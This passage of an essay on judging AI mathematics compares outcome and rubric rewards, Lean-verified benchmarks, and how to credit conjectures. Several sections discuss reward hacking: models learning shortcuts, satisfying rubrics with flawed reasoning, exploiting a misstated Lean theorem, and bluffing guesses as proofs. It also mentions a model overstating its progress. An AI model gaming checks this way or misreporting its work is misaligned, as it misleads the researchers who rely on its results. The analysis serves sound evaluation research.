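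These results can't be compared directly with June's because the problems and the scoring both changed. It is clearer that the cost of writing proofs is falling. First Proof reports that GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 in total, and refereeing ten solutions at June's pace takes about 15 working days. First Proof plans its next round for January 2027.

### How outcome rewards reinforce shortcuts

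Developers face the same choice of what to check when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Developers like outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, because a program can compute them quickly, but these rewards treat a correct answer reached by luck the same as one reached by a valid proof.

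Suppose a model derives the answer in half of its attempts and extrapolates from small cases in the other half. Derivations are long and reach the correct answer 40% of the time, while extrapolation succeeds 60% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 20 derivations and 30 extrapolations are rewarded. If the model then uses each method in proportion to its rewarded attempts, the share of extrapolation rises from 50% to 60%, and after two more rounds to 77%. Real training methods change a model more gradually, but in the same direction.

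Now suppose a judge also reads the solutions and accepts every derivation that reaches the correct answer, but only 10% of the successful extrapolations. The reward then goes to 20 derivations and 3 extrapolations, so extrapolation's share of the rewarded solutions falls to 13%. Even a judge that makes many errors would help, since training favours extrapolation only if the judge accepts more than two thirds of the successful ones. But the model might learn to write up extrapolations in a way that the judge nearly always accepts, and training would then favour extrapolation again.

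### The rubric-reward experiment

Mang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on their small Qwen3 model, training one copy with an outcome reward and another with a reward based on rubrics. Both copies practised on the same roughly 9,000 problems with the same settings. The rubric reward took four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. The rubric had to be fair to any valid method and to demand the steps that shortcuts skip, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero.
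2. Gemini scored a varied set of solutions against these rubrics.
3. The researchers trained another small Qwen3 model to predict Gemini's scores.
4. That model scored each attempt during training, and the score became the reward.

In the main test, each copy had 1,024 tries at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Gemini checked the reasoning behind the correct answers.

| Share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
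|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct final answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The rubric reward raised the number of problems with at least one sound solution from 8 to about 19. Across the test problems, unexplained jumps to the correct answer fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Unproved assumptions fell much less, from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer solutions, which have more places where an error can occur.

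Solving a problem once in 1,024 tries shows that a model can do it, but not what it usually does. Among the ordinary correct answers that people read, 33% were flawed with the rubric reward and 38% without it, a much smaller improvement than the AIME result suggests.

The large number of tries also gives the judge more chances to accept a flawed solution. Gemini accepts about 3% of them. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to a problem 50 times, always by unsound reasoning. If Gemini's mistakes are independent, it has a 78% chance of accepting at least one of the 50, which is enough for the problem to count as soundly solved. This could inflate the figures for both copies, though not necessarily by the same amount.

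### Larger models and learning to satisfy the rubric

Rewarding sound solutions more highly pushes a model of any size toward producing them, but the gain may differ for models larger or smaller than those tested. Mang and colleagues report results only for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and those models learned from a much stronger one, Gemini. Some of the improvement may come from Gemini's knowledge and not from the rubric format, and the researchers say they can't fully separate the two.

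A frontier model has no stronger model to write its rubrics. The experiment also left out problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer, which are the kind a frontier model has most to learn from. Experts could write the rubrics instead, but they would have to write one for every training problem. That may still take less of their time than grading, because one rubric can be used to grade thousands of attempts.

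The judge also has to recognize flaws in research-level proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for this, based on First Proof's June referee reports. The test contains 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct. A judge that rejected all 16 would be right 81% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's ability on this test. The test records each error the referees found, so researchers can check whether a judge objected to the right step.

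A model can also learn to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly. In the example the researchers gave Gemini, the task is to prove that four points form a square. One of the ten marks is for announcing a strategy, and others are for naming a theorem and stating a conclusion. A solution could earn these marks even if its calculations were wrong.

Of the correct answers that got all 10 points, 17.6% had flawed reasoning. Training pushes the model towards solutions that score 10, whether or not their reasoning is sound. The scoring model also stayed fixed while the model being trained improved, so it could not learn to detect new ways of getting a high score with flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues add that the scoring model might undervalue valid but unfamiliar reasoning.

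They did look for one trick, padding solutions to make them seem thorough. Longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24), which they take as evidence against padding. But solutions to hard problems tend to be both long and wrong, so this correlation could appear even if padding raised the score. A better test is to have people, or a judge that played no part in the training, compare long and short solutions to the same problem.

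### FrontierMath Erdős

Persuasive writing cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark that relies on this. Epoch AI launched it in September 2026 with 68 conjectures from problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. The benchmark needs no answer key, so it can use unsolved problems.

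A program called Comparator checks each submission. It requires the model's theorem statement, and every definition that statement uses, to match the benchmark's exactly. It rejects placeholders for missing steps and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, then rechecks the whole proof from scratch. An extrapolated formula, a numerical match or a conjecture would fail unless the model also proved it.

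Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none. GPT-6 Astra's total rises to five if we include a result that went over the cost limit and later attempts with larger budgets. Its attempts, including the benchmark run, cost over $220,000 in total.

One of the three extra results answers a question that Erdős dated to 1931. If the subsets of a set of n positive integers all have different sums, as the subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} do, must the set's largest element be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? GPT-6 Astra proved during the benchmark run that the answer is no, but the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so it doesn't count towards the score.

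GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Open problems are harder, so the need for a proof is probably not the main reason for the gap. When a model can do the mathematics, writing it in Lean is now cheap. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified proofs, four systems had scored 100% by 29 October 2026, one at 56 cents per problem.

Requiring a Lean proof can still understate a model's ability. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks many standard results, so a model with a correct argument may have to prove the ones it needs first. A Lean proof also doesn't have to include an explanation or credit earlier work. Bloom had to reinterpret the disproof of the 1931 question in terms of lattices to find a more natural way to understand it.

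### Whether the Lean statement matches the question

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to check that this statement says what the original question meant. One of the 68 conjectures, by Erdős and Straus, is that for every n > 2 there are positive integers x < y < z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

For n = 5, one solution is 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone writes the equation in Lean using division of natural numbers, which rounds down. Then 4/n is 1 for n = 3 and n = 4, and 0 for every larger n. In the first case x = 1, y = 2, z = 3 is a solution, because 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. In the second, x = 2, y = 3, z = 4 is a solution, because all three terms are 0. These two lines prove the misstated conjecture but give no evidence about the real one. Comparator would accept the proof because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. Training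 on the misstated version would reward the model for exploiting the mistake.

Sometimes a problem's original wording is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system settled nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but unambiguously solved only four of the problems. Part of another, number 741, concerns the "density" of a set, the share of whole numbers that belong to it. This share may not approach a limit as the range of numbers grows, so "density" can mean the limit, if there is one, or the highest or lowest level the share keeps returning to. The system disproved the claim for the limit and proved it for the highest level. The version for the lowest level is still open.

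Questions that ask for a value need extra care, because a model that can give any expression as its answer could simply restate the question. For example, the chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. A model could answer "the chromatic number of the plane" and prove in one line that this equals the required value. The value is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so FrontierMath Erdős has a separate conjecture for each. A test with an answer key could first compare the model's number with the key, then require a Lean proof of the statement containing that number.

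Fifty of the benchmark's formal statements came from a public library. An automated system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Developers who publish their own Lean proofs need the same kind of review. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point in August about ten results from OpenAI.

On 6 October, OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 papers on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean certificates, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

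Confirming that a Lean statement matches the intended theorem can be quick. The paper that proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. An expert who accepts those nine lines doesn't need to read the paper to know that the result is true.

The other 58% of the results, about 216 problems, had no complete certificate, so experts would have to read the proofs. At the pace of First Proof's June referees, that would take more than 300 working days. It could take much longer, because those referees read solutions of at most 12 pages. OpenAI's paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release.

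## Deciding whether finding answers heuristically counts as research skill

A test that accepts only proofs gives no credit to a solver who finds a correct formula but can't prove it. Mathematicians have long disagreed about how much such a discovery is worth, and how much a model's score means on a test that checks only final answers depends on who is right.

### Guessing as part of research

In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* (1954), Pólya distinguishes demonstrative reasoning, which proves theorems, from plausible reasoning, which supports conjectures. A mathematician has to guess a theorem before proving it, and guess the idea of the proof before working out the details. Demonstrative reasoning depends on being able to tell proofs from guesses, while someone reasoning plausibly has to judge which guesses are better. Pólya wanted students to learn both kinds of reasoning.

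Computers have since made plausible reasoning much more powerful. *Exploratory Experimentation and Computation*, by David Bailey and Jonathan Borwein, lists uses of experimental mathematics that include discovering new relationships, testing and especially falsifying conjectures, and exploring a possible result to see if it merits a formal proof. Finding a result is sometimes harder than proving it. American Scientist noted that the formula for π found by the PSLQ algorithm can be proved with elementary calculus, but infinitely many similar formulas are false.

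Many famous theorems also began as statements that nobody could prove, including Fermat's last theorem and the Mordell conjecture. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), gives the example of W. V. D. Hodge, whose proof of his theorem on harmonic forms was faulty because he didn't know enough analysis. Others supplied correct proofs, but mathematicians still credit Hodge because they judged that his insight outweighed the error.

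*Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* (Paseau, 2023) argues that evidence other than proof can justify a mathematical claim. This view is controversial, but guessing can be a research skill even if Paseau is wrong, because a guess that doesn't justify a theorem can still help someone discover it.

### The gluon formula

In February 2026, a model's guess led to a new result in particle physics about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has either plus or minus helicity. A textbook argument shows that if exactly one gluon has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero at *tree level*, which means counting only the simplest diagrams.

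The argument assumes that the gluons' momenta are generic, meaning that they have no special alignment. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, show that the amplitude can be nonzero when the momenta satisfy a condition they call half-collinear. This condition requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time directions, which physicists use as mathematical tools, so it can't be met in ordinary spacetime.

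The general expressions for these amplitudes grow quickly, and with six gluons there are already 32 terms. But when one incoming gluon decays into n − 1 outgoing ones, the amplitude is simply the product of

½(sₘ + tₘ) for m = 2, 3, ..., n − 1.

Here sₘ and tₘ are signs, +1 or −1. The sign sₘ depends on gluons m and m + 1, and tₘ depends on gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is 1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they don't, so the amplitude is 1, −1 or 0.

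The preprint, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) and Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) together show who did what:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Suspected that the amplitudes could be nonzero, and worked them out for 3 to 6 gluons | The physicists |
| Simplified those four results and guessed the formula for every n | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Proved the formula in about 12 hours | An internal OpenAI model |
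| Checked the calculations by hand and wrote the paper, in a week | The physicists |

None of the three accounts credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the proof. OpenAI also says the internal model, a version of GPT-5.2 with extra software around it, came up with the same formula. If the internal model did so without seeing the guess, the proof may not have depended on it.

GPT-5.2 Pro extrapolated its guess from the cases n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, but the guess had more support than a fit to four numbers, because each case is a formula that covers a whole range of momenta. The guess also passes tests that apply to every n. For example, a theorem of Steven Weinberg requires that as gluon n loses its energy, the amplitude for n gluons becomes the amplitude for n − 1 gluons multiplied by half the sum of two particular signs. The last factor in the guessed formula is this multiplier, and the other factors are the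 formula for n − 1 gluons.

Passing this test doesn't prove the formula, because a wrong formula could agree with the right one whenever gluon n has almost no energy. The proof instead uses a recursion that builds each amplitude from smaller groups of gluons:

1. In the recursion, a group of two or more outgoing gluons contributes a product with one factor for each place where the group can be cut in two. The variance of the gluons' directions, weighted by energy, equals a sum with one term for each cut. The variance is positive, so at least one term is positive, and a positive term makes the matching factor zero. The whole product is therefore zero.
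2. Every part of the recursion that puts outgoing gluons into such groups disappears. Only the part that keeps them all separate remains.
3. Conservation of momentum turns the remaining part into the formula.

The physicists also confirmed the formula directly from the recursion. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites the gluon result as established.

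This is good evidence that a model's guess can contribute to research. But the physicists had chosen the problem, suspected that the usual argument had a loophole and derived the data. In an answer-checked test, the question's author does this kind of work before the model sees the question. Bessis (2026) argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that this work can be the hardest part. For the theorem he considers his second best, the exact statement and the proof were straightforward once he had the right definitions.

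### Jaffe and Quinn on unlabelled speculation

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn accept that mathematics begins with speculation. They object when authors present speculation as established fact, because other researchers then don't know which results they can build on.

Unproved claims can also discourage others from looking for a proof. Mathematicians don't usually give credit for the same result twice, and "filling in the details of a theorem by X" earns much less credit than "verifying a conjecture of X". In 1973, Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues had been working on the same problem, but they stopped after the announcement and resumed only two years later, when no proof had appeared. They eventually found two proofs of the result, and Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

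Bessis describes doing something similar. He announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

Jaffe and Quinn propose that authors label speculation by their choice of words. Authors should call an unproved statement a "conjecture", not a "theorem", and call the argument for it "motivation" or a "supporting argument", not a "proof". They should "predict" a result instead of claiming to "show" it. Jaffe and Quinn also propose that a major share of the credit go to whoever later proves the result.

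Atiyah found their tone authoritarian and thought credit should depend on how much the conjecture and the proof each contributed. Saunders Mac Lane was stricter, writing in the same collection of replies that "it is not mathematics until it is finally proved".

An answer-checked test removes the label entirely, since a proved number and a guessed one get the same mark.

### Thurston on understanding

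Jaffe and Quinn criticized William Thurston for never fully publishing his proof of a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that he had a complete proof, and that the difficulty was conveying it to people who didn't share his way of thinking. He sent notes on the subject to about 1,200 people. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote Thurston's essay without mentioning that he was defending his own work.

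His main argument is that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. He writes that people who print out the first 10,000 primes often find they didn't want a list of answers. His account of his early work on foliations, which divide a space into layers, shows that proofs can also discourage further work. He proved and published important theorems, but within a few years most people had left the field. His papers were hard to learn from, and others thought he would soon solve whatever was left.

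Thurston thought that people judge whether a proof is right mainly by thinking about its ideas, though he did not want weaker standards of proof. His example was Andrew Wiles's recent proof of Fermat's last theorem, which experts had accepted as basically correct long before anyone could check the details. In December 1993, Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the details were still inconclusive. The proof did have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. The experts had been right about the theorem and most of the approach, but they had accepted a proof that was not yet valid.

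In Thurston's view, neither a correct number nor a Lean proof is worth much until people learn something from it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, applies this view to recent AI results and calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work. This is a reasonable way to value a result but a less useful way to test a solver, because how much people learn also depends on what they already know.

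### Whether answer-finding predicts proof-writing

The evidence so far suggests that models' abilities to find answers and to prove them are related, but only loosely, so it matters which one a test measures. On IMProofBench, the correlation between answer scores and proof scores is 0.51. On IneqMath, Grok 4 found more correct answers than GPT-5 but gave far fewer acceptable solutions. A score based only on final answers can therefore separate a weak model from a strong one, but it's a poor way to choose between two strong ones.

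Someone can be good at finding answers heuristically without being good at proving them, because the reasons for believing a statement may not help prove it. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have known for about a century of a probabilistic heuristic that explains very well why the conjecture should be true, but proving it would require finding techniques strong enough to make the heuristic rigorous.

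### Whether the solver knows how good a guess is

Pólya's skill of telling a better guess from a worse one is valuable in research because it helps people decide what to try to prove. A test could measure it by asking for a probability with each answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

| | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
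| Model A | 95% on all 100 questions | 60 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 95% on 50 questions, 25% on the other 50 | 48 and 12 | 0.11 |

The last column shows the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), averaged over all the questions. Both models score 60% on a test that checks only final answers, but a researcher would learn much more from model B, because its confident answers are nearly all correct.

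Models have a mixed record on this. Naskręcki found that in the one correct attempt at his Tier 4 problem, the model called its answer "our best guess". On the stable-graph problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that three values implied a quadratic formula, which was wrong. Gowers describes a subtler fault in GPT-5.6 Pro, which often admits that it hasn't solved an open problem but reports reducing it to a much narrower question. He writes that this sounds promising until it has happened five times without obvious progress. The model seems to overestimate how close it is to a proof.

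### Whether the skill works on open problems

An answer-checked problem has a known answer, usually one with a neat form, so a solver's guesses are more reliable than they would be in research. Suppose a search finds the right formula for 80% of the quantities that have a neat one and returns a false match in 10% of all other cases.

- On 100 test problems that all have neat answers, it finds 80 correct formulas and 2 false ones, so 98% of its formulas are correct.
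- On 100 open problems of which only 5 have neat answers, it finds 4 correct formulas and about 10 false ones, so only about 29% are correct.

The search works equally well in both cases, but a solver used to the test would trust it far too much on open problems.

The gluon formula was a better test of this because nobody knew beforehand that a short formula existed. But the physicists had good reason to expect one. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who was not an author of the paper, told OpenAI that complicated expressions in this field frequently turn out to be very simple.

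By August 2026, models had solved much better-known open problems. Gowers was writing a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was to construct a non-sofic group, which he called one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. He noted that models could also prove difficult statements, but that nearly all of their most famous results were examples or counterexamples.

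He doubted that models have a special talent for examples. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and make many attempts that will probably fail, which happens to suit some ways of finding examples. He thought humans still had a better "nose" for when they are making progress. If a proof takes 12 steps and each offers 10 choices, there are a trillion paths to try. Someone who can rule out all but two choices at each step has only 4,096.

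Gowers expected his assessment to become outdated quickly, and the strongest results since then have been theorems. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude, both concern every zero of the zeta function, so finding an example could not have proved either one. The strongest current systems can therefore help prove major theorems as well as find answers.

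These systems may still lack the "nose" that Gowers describes. A proof would convince him that they have it if the method were new and surprising, hard to find by accident, and natural in hindsight. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but can't test for those qualities. A model that can prove theorems may also have reached a particular answer without proving it.

### A rule for credit

Conjectures clearly deserve some credit, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much. A test could follow this rule:

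| Submission | What it must contain | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Proved answer | A valid derivation, or one with gaps that a specialist could fill routinely | 1 |
| Conjecture stated as such | A precise statement, the evidence for it and what remains to be proved | Up to 0.4 |
| Answer alone | No claim about how the solver found it | 0 |
| Guess presented as proof | An argument that lacks an essential idea, even if the answer is correct | −1 |

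The figure of 0.4 is a choice, but it should be well above 0 and well below 1. Suppose a solver can submit a conjecture for 0.4 points or present it as a proof, which scores 1 if the graders accept it and −1 if they reject it. If the graders accept a false proof with probability q, bluffing has an expected score of 2q − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when q is above 70%. If a rejected proof scored 0 instead of −1, the threshold would be 40%. Under First Proof's October rules, which give an admitted partial result 0, the threshold is 50%.

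Credit for conjectures shouldn't be much higher either. In his reply to Jaffe and Quinn, the historian Jeremy Gray worried that if mathematicians could publish speculation labeled as such, they might try less hard to prove it. If conjectures earn at most 0.4, a solver who finds the proof still gains at least 0.6 more.

The share of the 0.4 credit that a conjecture receives should depend on the evidence for it. A formula that agrees only with the values used to fit it should receive little or none. A formula that also predicts new values or passes independent tests, as the gluon formula did, should receive more. A solver who searched for a closed form should also report how many constants and formulas they tried.

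Gray also raised the case of an author who sincerely believes that a flawed proof is complete. The rule gives such a proof the same score as a bluff, because graders can't reliably tell the two apart and a reader who relies on the proof is misled either way. A solver who is unsure about a step can avoid the penalty by marking it as unproved.

Graders should apply the rule to each claim in a solution separately. If a solver of the olympiad tiling problem proves that 2112 tiles are enough but only conjectures that no smaller number works, the construction should earn credit as a proof and the lower bound as a conjecture.

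When several people or models contribute to a result, the paper should state who did each part, as the gluon paper does. GPT-5.2 Pro then gets credit for the conjecture, the internal model for the proof, and the physicists for the problem, the data and the checking.
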